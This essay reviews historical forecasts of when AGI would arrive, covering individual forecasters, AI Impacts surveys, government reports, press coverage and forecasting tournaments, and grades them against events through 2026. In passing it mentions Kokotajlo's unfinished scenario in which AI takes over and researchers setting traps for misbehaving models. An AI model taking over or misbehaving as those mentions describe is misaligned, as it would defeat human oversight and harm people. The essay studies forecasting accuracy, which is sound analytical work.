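Legg has since restated his main forecast. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he now means an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, and he expects full AGI, which would include feats such as developing new scientific theories, three to six years later. His 2009 post said only "roughly human level", which could mean either minimal or full AGI.

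### The argument from scale

When OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen saw a different route to AGI from the one Legg had sketched. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Branwen argued that researchers might not need to find many more algorithms, because simple networks would become more intelligent if developers made them much larger and trained them on much more data.

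The essay explains why predicting text might be enough. A model that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits of information to correct each guess. This falls to about 5 bits once it has learned which letters are common, and to about 2 by the time its sentences begin to make sense. People need about 0.7. The remaining errors are rare but hard to remove, such as a dead character speaking again or ice cream melting in the freezer. To avoid them, a model has to get facts, causes and motives right. Small networks can rely on memorised fragments, but when the data are varied enough, learning a general rule, such as how to add, takes less room than memorising every example.

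Branwen had once dismissed this as numerology. Even in 2020 he had expected the gains to start shrinking before models reached GPT-3's size, but they did not. In a footnote he extended the curve, "irresponsibly" in his word, and estimated that matching human prediction would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's computing power. That would happen in 2027 if the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, or in 2038 if developers waited for the cost to fall to about a billion dollars. He added that most people expected the 3.4-month doubling to break down, and training runs have grown much more slowly since.

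Branwen was right about the mechanism but misjudged how people would respond. He thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race because Google and DeepMind did not believe in scaling the way OpenAI's leaders did. In October 2025 he added a note conceding that GPT-3 had roughly started one.

The blogger nostalgebraist was among those who had read the same argument and rejected it in writing. *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021) predicted that bigger models would be useful but not "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. This forecast of what language models would become was wrong. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best models went from 60 percent in early 2024 to 94 percent by May 2026. Part of that gain came from training by reward and from longer computation before answering, so it does not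 show what size alone can do.

### Kokotajlo's five years

Daniel Kokotajlo published a much more detailed forecast, *What 2026 looks like*, in August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT. He imagined 2022, then what would follow from it in 2023, and so on to 2026. He presented it as the most plausible detailed story he could write, and expected reality to diverge from it quickly.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (Spicer, 2025) grades the first three years of Kokotajlo's forecast. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) is an interview with Kokotajlo about all five. The table draws on both, and on the public record for a few items.

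| Year | What he got right | What he got wrong | Spicer's grades: right, partly right, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies tune language models into chatbots that are fun but erratic; software for chaining prompts together appears; excitement builds | The leading models all handle images as well as text | 7, 1, 1 |
| 2023 | Training costs pass $100 million; revenue can repay them within about a year; excitement is intense, but most new apps don't work yet | Self-driving cars seem far off (two companies were selling driverless rides in San Francisco) | 5, 4, 1 |
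| 2024 | The largest training run uses about 5×10^25 operations; any effect on GDP is too small to detect | Excitement fades and user growth slows; new factories ease the chip shortage; AI propaganda is everywhere; Kamala Harris is elected | 7, 4, 5 |
| 2025 | Developers make models run for longer instead of making them bigger; researchers set traps for misbehaving models and get confusing results | AI first matches experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy (this happened in 2022); agents emerge from training on games | not graded |
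| 2026 | AI assistants finally do serious paid work; chips are scarce | Chatbots have hundreds of millions of regular users (there are over a billion); the internet splits into political territories with separate software | not graded |

Spicer's yearly figures add up to 19 right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong out of 35, although the totals in his table are slightly off. He spent about an hour on the grading and mostly followed his intuition. Spicer counted the absence of substantially bigger models in 2024 among Kokotajlo's most impressive predictions, but Collier thought that some bigger models had appeared. Scott Alexander, who later wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, claimed in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", but listed exceptions, including the American restrictions on chip exports to China, which began in 2022 and not in 2024 as Kokotajlo had predicted.

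As Spicer noticed, Kokotajlo forecast technology better than society, and when he misjudged technology, he tended to expect too little progress. He predicted that in 2024 models would still lose track when they reasoned in notes to themselves. That September, OpenAI released o1, which did this well enough that competitors copied its approach. His largest error was about propaganda. He told Collier that he was probably wrong about it, though he thought a large effect might have gone unnoticed. He also admitted that he had overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories.

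When Collier asked how he had done it, Kokotajlo said he had reasoned about the obvious next step. A model that predicts text can be trained to hold a conversation, then to write out intermediate steps, and then to work with copies of itself in what he called "bureaucracies" and developers now call agent frameworks. He estimated costs and model sizes by extending existing trends, drawing partly on Ajeya Cotra's work. He thought he had been lucky with the exact years.

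Kokotajlo's published story stops in 2026. In a comment he added after ChatGPT's release, he said that his median forecast in 2021 had been about 2029, and that AI took over in his unfinished draft for 2027. He suspected that many readers who expected AGI in twenty years or more had found the story reasonable without seeing where it led. The published text was a specific and largely accurate warning of rapid progress, but it left out the takeover, so it does not count as a public warning of one in 2021.

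### Aschenbrenner and Yudkowsky

In June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published the essay *Situational Awareness*. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", and by then forecasts of this kind were reaching a much larger audience. Aschenbrenner wrote that training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, that better algorithms added as much again, and that further gains came from "unhobbling", his term for giving models tools, memory and time to think. He argued that four years of such growth had taken models from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2) to that of a bright high-school student (GPT-4), and that four more would bring them to the level of an AI researcher.

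His technical predictions have mostly held up. He expected models to master GPQA within a generation or two, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review from May 2026, puts the actual time at about eighteen months. The same review credits him with seeing early that electricity would limit data centres, but finds that his political forecasts did worse. A scorecard that borrows his title, *Situational Awareness* (2026), rates three of his eight main predictions as on track, four as open or too early to grade, and one as clearly wrong. He had predicted that open models, which anyone can download, would fade. The scorecard's writer used AI for a good part of the text and asked readers to check the grades. The date of his central forecast is still a year away. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 update now agrees with that date, and expects AI to be able to replace the best AI researchers in 2027.

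Eliezer Yudkowsky warned about advanced AI earlier and more persistently than almost anyone, but his record on dates is mixed. Around 2001, his Singularity Institute expected its own AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. He later argued that nobody could predict when AGI would arrive, and he criticised forecasts that claimed to do so based on the brain's computing power.

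In 2017 Yudkowsky made a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan on whether AI would destroy the world before 2030. Caplan paid him $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here on 1 January 2030. The bet is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believed, though people often cite it as his forecast. Its terms amount to a thirteen-year loan at about 5.5 percent a year above inflation, which someone short of cash might accept even if he thought the world was safe. Yudkowsky also said he was partly trying to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets.

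In December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, Yudkowsky guessed that scaling it up would not produce AGI and that AGI would take "*surprisingly* long from here". In his next sentence, he gave parents conceiving a child that day a fair chance of seeing it reach kindergarten, which would be in 2028 or 2029. The wait he called surprisingly long was therefore shorter than almost any forecast in the older collections.

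### Dated forecasts of slow progress

Sceptics seldom give dates, but Rodney Brooks (2018) did. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Many gave the earliest year something could happen. He correctly predicted that car companies would miss their target of selling self-driving cars by about 2020. But he was too pessimistic about driverless taxis. He predicted that a service able to pick people up and drop them off anywhere within part of a major American city would arrive no earlier than 2032, and Waymo opened one to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. Brooks has stressed that remote staff still help Waymo's cars out of difficulties.

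Brooks also predicted that a generally recognised "next big thing" in AI, beyond deep learning, would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He later decided that large language models fitted the description and had arrived on time. That judgement seems generous, because these models are themselves deep learning, and the event he had in mind has arguably not happened. But he does look for his own mistakes. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) has one section on what he nearly got wrong and another on what he failed to foresee. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he makes predictions up to the start of 2036, including some about humanoid robots and language models. He expects robot hands to remain far clumsier than human ones throughout that period. He now plans to review each of his remaining 2018 predictions when its date comes up.

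Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a specific reason for thinking language models would fail. In a podcast in January 2022, he said that if you push a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. In January 2025 he predicted that within five years nobody sensible would use language models as the central part of an AI system. They remain central at the end of 2026, but his forecast runs until January 2030. His broader claim, that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence, has not been tested, because no system has reached that level and the best ones now combine language models with much else.

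In March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". The title was wrong about the next few years of progress, but his narrower predictions were more accurate. In December 2022, before GPT-4 appeared, he correctly predicted that it would still make foolish errors and invent facts. In March 2024, he predicted that the year would bring several models at about GPT-4's level, a price war and no reliable cure for invented facts, and he was right about all three.

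In 2022 Marcus also offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AI would not manage three of five tasks by 2029. The tasks included working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. Musk did not take the bet. Two years later Marcus bet Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, that AI would not manage eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, some of them at the level of a Pulitzer or Nobel prize. Brundage staked ten times as much as Marcus, so he could expect to profit only if his chance of winning was better than ten in eleven.

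### Geoffrey Hinton, too early and too late

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel prize, made one of the most quoted failed forecasts. In the autumn of 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years have now passed. Programs read some kinds of scan very well, but hospitals still employ radiologists for the rest of the job, and in 2025 American radiology training programmes offered a record number of places. Hinton said that year that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the reading of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

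On AI in general he made the opposite mistake. When he left Google in May 2023, he said that he had until recently thought machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He now predicted 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043, "without much confidence". Branwen quotes a joke he made about scaling in 2020, that the answer to "life, the universe and everything" was 4.398 trillion parameters (2 to the power of 42). But by his own account, he did not take the possibility seriously for another two or three years.

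His two errors are compatible, because an expert can overestimate how soon programs will take over a job that involves patients, paperwork and legal duties, and still underestimate how fast the programs will improve.

### Could they have been lucky?

If enough people name a year, someone will probably be right by chance. Suppose AGI arrives in 2028 and each of the 95 forecasters in the older collection had a 5 percent chance of naming a year within two years of that. About five of them would have done so by luck. We would remember only Legg, but his date would prove very little by itself.

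A forecast that explains why AI will improve is less likely to be right by luck than one that only gives a date, because the explanation can fail in more ways. Moravec said that AI would improve as researchers got faster machines, and it did, though most of his colleagues in the 1970s disagreed. His adviser John McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. Branwen named Moravec, Legg, Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and Jürgen Schmidhuber as the few people who had foreseen the rise of deep learning. But he drew up the list in 2020, when he already knew which explanation had proved right. A fair test would also count everyone who held an equally definite theory in 2010 and turned out to be wrong, and nobody has compiled that list. Even those who believed in scale did not know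 how much it would improve AI. Branwen knew of no one who had predicted quantitatively what GPT-3 would be able to do.

Repeated success is stronger evidence, and Kokotajlo has the best claim to it. His 19 correct predictions are not independent, though, because many follow from a single judgment that companies would keep improving language models and people would pay for them. Someone who made that judgment by luck would also have got a dozen details right. The order he predicted for chatbots, longer reasoning and agents is harder to attribute to one lucky guess, since each step could have failed while the others succeeded. Marcus has also been right repeatedly about AI's unreliability, and he deserves credit by the same standard.

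The table gives the drift in each forecaster's predicted date, where 0 means the forecaster kept to the same date. For forecasts given as a range, it uses the midpoint.

| Forecaster | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, brain-level hardware | 1974: about 1984, with Apollo-scale spending | 1988: 2020 to 2030, for $10,000 | about 3 |
| Moravec, brain-level hardware | 1988: 2020 to 2030, for $10,000 | 2004: about 2030, for $1,000 | 0.3 |
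| Kurzweil, human-level AI | 1999: 2029 | 2024: 2029 | 0 |
| Legg, AGI | 2009: about 2027 | 2025: 2028, for "minimal AGI" | 0.1 |
| Kokotajlo, AGI or expert-level AI | 2021: about 2029 | early 2026: 2030 | 0.2 |

These figures are well below 1 except in Moravec's early years, when he was also changing what he expected people to pay. Kurzweil, Legg and Kokotajlo did not keep AI a constant number of years away. But a stubborn forecaster can stick to a date as easily as a well-informed one, so a steady date is not evidence of insight. Kurzweil held to 2029 while many of his forecasts for 2019 failed. Legg's figure depends on which of his current milestones matches his old one, "roughly human level." If that meant what he now calls full AGI, his date has moved from about 2027 to between 2031 and 2034, a drift of about 0.3.

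Kokotajlo told Collier that over the past decade the "sensible moderates" had kept losing to people with bolder forecasts. He granted that some people at AI companies, including Amodei, had been too bold, but he thought far more people had dismissed AGI as science fiction. The views of a few well-known people are not enough to settle whether he was right about those proportions.

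## What surveys, official reports and the press said

Well-known forecasters are mostly people with strong views about AI, because those are the people who publish forecasts. A survey is better evidence of what a profession believed, since the organiser decides whom to ask. Many outsiders also got their idea of expert opinion from surveys, usually through a government report or a newspaper.

### Polls before 2016

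A 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field asked how many years would pass before a computer showed "intelligence at adult human level". *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), published in *Nature*, gave the results. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints them as percentages, but the figures add up to 62, so they are almost certainly numbers of people. On that reading, nobody chose five years, one person chose ten, 17 chose twenty, 19 chose fifty and 25 chose more than fifty. About 29 percent expected human-level AI within twenty years, and about 40 percent expected it to take more than fifty.

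The poll came two years after *Life* printed Minsky's disputed forecast of three to eight years. The median answer was fifty years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that this was longer than in almost any later survey. However, the form seems to have offered only five options, so someone who expected 35 years may have ticked fifty. Michie treated the poll only as opinion, and wrote that nobody yet had an objective basis for predicting how fast machine intelligence would develop.

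AI researchers seemed more pessimistic by 2006, when Dartmouth College held a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of its 1956 AI workshop. The organisers polled the audience with electronic voting devices. The audience included all the surviving participants of the original workshop and a group of graduate students with military research funding. One question asked when machines would first be able to simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who voted, nine said within 25 years, fifty said more than fifty years, and another fifty said never. "Every other aspect" is a demanding standard, and some of those who said never may have been thinking of consciousness or feelings. Still, 81 percent of the voters put the goal beyond 2056 or ruled it out. The organisers did not publish the figures, but Müller and Bostrom later obtained and published them.

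People who attended meetings about AGI expected it sooner. At a 2009 AGI conference, the median estimates from 21 participants were 2040 for passing a Turing test and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel prize. In 2011, the median estimate from 35 people at a conference in Oxford was 2050 for human-level AI.

To get a broader sample, Müller and Bostrom wrote to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013 and asked when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They received 170 responses to 549 requests, or 31 percent. People who belonged to two groups count twice in that total.

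| Group | Responses | Response rate | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

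People usually quote the overall median of 2040, but it depends heavily on who replied. AGI conference attendees supplied 42 percent of the responses, and theirs was the only group with a median before 2048. The median for the most-cited researchers was 2050, based on 29 responses.

Müller and Bostrom remarked in their introduction that predictions of AI tend to cluster around 25 years away, no matter when people are asked. The median in their own survey was about 27 years away. When asked which lines of research would contribute most, respondents chose cognitive science most often (48 percent), ahead of artificial neural networks (40 percent), faster hardware (37 percent) and large datasets (36 percent). The language models of the 2020s depend on the last three.

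### The AI Impacts surveys

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences, asking almost the same questions each time. The first two surveys covered two conferences, and the third covered six publication venues. The table combines figures from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, with the published results of the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

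| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation of labour, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The year 2047 comes from averaging researchers' forecasts, although people often describe it as the year the median researcher named. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10 percent chance in 10 years, 50 percent in 30 and 90 percent in 80. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year at which the average reached 50 percent. A minority who are confident that AI will come soon can make the early part of that average rise much sooner.

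From 2016 to 2023, the 50 percent date for HLMI moved from 2061 to 2047, which is 14 years earlier in seven calendar years, a drift of −2. The expected wait shrank from 45 years to 24, or three years for each year that passed. If researchers had still expected a 45-year wait in 2023, the date would have been 2068. This shrinking wait does not fit the claim that advanced AI was always a decade away, and no survey described so far had a median wait as short as ten years.

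Nearly all of the change in the forecast date came in the last fourteen months. Between 2016 and 2022 it moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. A preliminary report, *2022 AI expert survey results*, described the wait as about eight years shorter than in 2016, but six of those years were due to the passage of time.

AI Impacts ran the 2022 survey between 12 June and 3 August, four months before ChatGPT was released. Scaling laws and the description of GPT-3 had been in print for more than two years. Yet researchers had hardly changed their date for machines that could do every task, and they had moved their date for full automation of labour 28 years further into the future. They made the big revision in the survey of October 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out. Grace and colleagues checked whether adding four publication venues to the sample explained the revision, and found that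 researchers from those venues held similar opinions to the rest. So the profession as a whole did not foresee the change from the published research, and revised its forecasts after the products were in general use.

This is odd, because most researchers believed their own areas were speeding up. In all three surveys, a majority (67 percent in 2016, 56 percent in 2022 and 60 percent in 2023) said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area than in the first.

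Only 15 percent of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey responded, so its figures could be misleading if they thought differently from the rest. To reduce this risk, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers offered payment and described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered any question, 95 percent reached the end. The organisers also looked up details of non-respondents. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were somewhat less likely to answer and tended to expect HLMI earlier, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. AI safety researchers were probably keener than others to take part, but only about a tenth of respondents said they were particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Neither group could account for a shift of thirteen years.

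### The same question asked in different words

The wording of AI Impacts' question affected the forecasts more than who answered it. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents a question about either HLMI, which covers every task, or full automation of labour, which covers every occupation. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so different opinions about AI cannot explain the 69-year gap between their forecasts in 2023. The gap was 75 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022.

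Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before respondents gave a date for full automation, they had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about such a job will probably give a later date than people asked about "tasks" in general.

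A third version of the question asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If that pace continued, the median area would get there in 19 years. The three versions, put to the same profession in the same month, produced estimates of 19, 24 and 93 years.

Even within the HLMI question, the wording made a large difference. Half of the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities ("in how many years will there be a 50 percent chance?"), and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). The first method put an even chance at 2040, 17 years after the survey, and the second put it at 2057, 34 years after. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

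If respondents had firm knowledge of when AI would arrive, they would not give such different answers to equivalent questions, so a single survey date is a poor guide. Changes over time are more informative because AI Impacts repeated the same wording, and the effects of that wording should largely cancel out. Forecasts under both framings moved sharply earlier between 2022 and 2023. Even the fixed-years framing, which produces later dates, gave an earlier date in 2023 than the combined forecast of 2022.

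### One chance in ten

News reports and official documents mostly quote the year by which forecasts give a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but anyone deciding whether to prepare also needs to know the earlier year by which they give a 10 percent chance. In 2016 the pooled forecast gave a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2025. In 2022 that year moved back to 2029, and in 2023 it moved up to 2027.

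These figures are remarkable for a profession that supposedly thought advanced AI was far off. Helen Toner remembers a long 2016 blog post as a bold argument for short timelines, and it defended a chance of more than 10 percent that advanced AI would arrive by 2036. The post was cautious compared with researchers who had no special interest in the subject, who that same year collectively gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2025.

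AI Impacts averages respondents' probability curves, so its figure of 10 percent by 2025 doesn't show that the typical researcher was worried about that year. Everyone may have thought HLMI by 2025 unlikely, or one in five may have given it a 50 percent chance and the rest none. But the surveys show that experts as a group never ruled out an early date. HLMI did not arrive by 2022, the 10 percent date in Müller and Bostrom's survey, or by 2025. Neither forecast failed, because something with a one-in-ten chance usually doesn't happen.

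The early dates also moved differently from the medians. Between 2016 and 2022 the 10 percent date slipped from 2025 to 2029, or about 0.7 years per year. That is fairly close to the one year per year that would keep it "always the same distance away". Someone who followed only the early date would have seen it move later over those six years, just before progress became fast.

### Predictions for particular tasks

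The surveys also ask about narrower tasks, and those forecasts can be checked sooner. The researchers surveyed in 2016 erred in both directions. They expected AI to be able to write a high-school history essay worthy of a good grade by 2026, but chatbots could do so about three years earlier. They also expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022, but no robot could do so by then.

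In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to build a complete payment-processing website and to fine-tune a language model by itself. Coding agents were doing both kinds of work by 2026. But of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, the forecast dates for 15 had moved later by 2023. The survey defined feasibility generously, counting any task that a leading laboratory could manage within a year if it chose to.

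The clearest miss was in mathematics. AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The median estimate was about 2054, according to Todd.

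In September 2026, the same month as those results, OpenAI released an AI solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. By October, Todd writes, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859. He had found it with the company's model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Researchers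 had expected to wait thirty years for something of this kind, and it took less than two. Alpöge's guidance can hardly account for an error of 28 years.

Other forecasters also thought such a result unlikely. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, gave it a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. Even in 2025, a quarter of the members of an expert panel that Sarma and colleagues describe put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040 at about 30 percent or less. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it publicly, in July 2025. Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

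A single task chosen in hindsight is weak evidence about the whole survey, and choosing laundry folding instead would make the same researchers look too optimistic. But mathematics was a fair test of how well they understood their own field, because it doesn't require robots, customers or changes in the law, so the usual reasons for slow adoption don't apply.

### What official reports made of expert opinion

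In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, written by a committee of its National Science and Technology Council. The committee agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades". It concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy.

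The committee had read Müller and Bostrom's survey. Elsewhere in the report it noted that half of the respondents had thought human-level AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040, and it recommended repeating such surveys to see how opinion changed. A median 24 years away is compatible with "decades", but the committee's phrase "at least" treats the median as a minimum. An official who relied on the committee's summary would have concluded that human-level AI could not arrive before about 2036, although the same respondents had given a 10 percent chance of it by 2022, six years after the report.

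The committee hedged its forecast by advising the government to monitor progress towards AI milestones, at home and abroad, and by asking companies to warn officials if a milestone seemed likely to arrive soon. The forecast has not yet proved wrong, since no system matches people at everything.

A month earlier, a panel of academics and industry researchers had published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, the first report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). It described what AI might do in a typical North American city by 2030, in areas such as transport, health care and education. The panel contrasted its view with "more fantastic predictions" in the popular press and found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". This reassurance was about machines with lasting aims of their own, which the panel thought unlikely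 in the near future. It did expect useful applications of AI to change the economy and society by 2030. A reader in 2016 could conclude from both reports that AI deserved attention for what it was already doing and that human-level AI was not yet a pressing concern.

Nine years later, in January 2025, the first full *International AI Safety Report* offered no such consensus. The report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired and about thirty governments backed, said that experts variously thought it possible that AI would advance "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly", even over the coming months. After the text was finished in early December, OpenAI announced test results for o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, and Bengio added a note before publication calling them a significant advance.

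The *International AI Safety Report 2026* forecast that AI would improve across many specialised fields by 2028 to 2030, but said that experts disagreed on how much and when. It said that if existing trends continued, models could reach the level of professional research across specialised sciences within a few years. It also warned that some abilities appear suddenly. For example, models abruptly got better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagreed about whether anyone could have predicted such jumps.

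This summarized expert opinion better than the 2016 summary because it included the early dates, but it was much harder to use. A minister who reads that progress may be slow, rapid or extremely rapid learns that the experts don't know, and can cite the sentence to support almost any policy. The sentence also can't turn out to be wrong, so it isn't specific enough to count as a warning. The remark about research-level science is more specific. OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes came seven months later, though only in mathematics.

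### What newspapers printed

Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied *New York Times* coverage of AI from 1986 to mid-2016 in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They paid online workers to read paragraphs that mentioned AI and rate their tone and the hopes or fears they expressed. Coverage increased sharply after 2009. Optimistic paragraphs outnumbered pessimistic ones throughout the thirty years, but worries about losing control of AI became more common towards the end.

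A regular reader would have met more enthusiasm than alarm, and by 2016 would probably have come across the idea that AI could escape human control. The study doesn't show how soon that reader would have expected this to happen, because Fast and Horvitz measured the mood of articles rather than the dates they predicted. An article could be enthusiastic about a medical program without implying anything about human-level AI, or describe a danger set in the next century.

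The AI Impacts surveys brought researchers' views to the public more directly. According to the *FAQ*, the paper on the first survey was the 16th most discussed scientific paper in the world in 2017. Its headline result was an even chance of HLMI within 45 years. Anyone who heard about it that year would have been right to conclude that the experts expected HLMI in the 2060s.

After AI Impacts released the 2023 survey results in January 2024, press articles based on the same paper emphasized different findings. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* led with the dates, including the one-in-ten chance that this would happen within three years. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* led with the danger. It mentioned some near dates, such as a best-selling novel by AI before 2030, but treated them lightly. In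 the same survey, 55 percent of the researchers said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

After ChatGPT's release, readers also heard from the heads of AI companies, who gave much earlier dates. Axios collected several in February 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AGI was "probably a handful of years away". Dario Amodei expected models to become better than people at almost everything over the next two or three years. Sam Altman of OpenAI had reportedly told Donald Trump that AGI would arrive during his new presidential term, which ends in January 2029.

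Axios argued that "a few years" is a convenient forecast, near enough to excite people and far enough away for them to forget it. That is a good reason for suspicion, and writing down the dates lets people check the forecasts later. None of the three forecasts has expired yet, although Amodei's will expire next month on its earliest reading.

The article gave little evidence that the date had already slipped. It said technology leaders had promised "incredible advances" when ChatGPT came out, but it quoted nobody and gave no year for AGI, so there is no earlier date to compare. "Incredible advances" is also a fair description of what followed over the next few years. To show how far AI still had to go, the article cited models that miscounted the letters in a word and a Google advertisement in which an AI got the market share of Gouda cheese wrong. These errors showed that the products were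 unreliable, but they turned out to be a poor guide to whether AI could do difficult mathematics within two years.

The survey figures could support that article's doubts, since the latest published median for HLMI was still 2047. Forecasts by company leaders and the average researcher were about twenty years apart, and newspapers rarely printed both together. The leaders' dates were better informed than the researchers' because they had seen unreleased models, but less trustworthy because they had products to sell.

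A gap of this kind still exists between AI companies and the public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American adults and the staff of Anthropic, which published the study. It found that 91 percent of the staff and 39 percent of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. In 2009, even the enthusiasts at the AGI conference did not expect AI to do research of that quality until 2045. More than half of Anthropic's staff, but 5 percent of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current job by 2030.

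## Forecasting tournaments whose questions have been settled

Participants in a forecasting tournament know that their answers will be checked, which people who answer surveys rarely expect. The organisers write questions that an outsider can settle later, record everyone's probabilities before a deadline and then score them, often with prize money for accuracy. The questions have to be narrow for this to work, so a tournament can show whether people foresaw a model passing a particular mathematics test, but it provides much less evidence about whether they foresaw AGI.

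Organisers often invite superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2 percent of a geopolitical tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015.

The earliest AI questions gave little sign that forecasters were too cautious. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 of them from Metaculus. Its review of the 69 that had clear answers (Open Philanthropy, 2023) cited a July 2021 analysis of 64 settled AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected progress to be faster than it was. The large underestimates of progress came in the following year.

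### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who leads a machine-learning group at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. About 60 to 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform for professional forecasters. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other two test whether a model can recognise actions in videos and objects in pictures altered to fool it.

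| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result | Within the forecasters' 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No, far above |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No, above |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

The best MATH score in August 2021 was 6.9 percent. The forecasters expected it to almost double in a year, but it rose sevenfold. They did not expect a score above 50 percent until 2025. Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly bold, and he suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have predicted less progress than he did.

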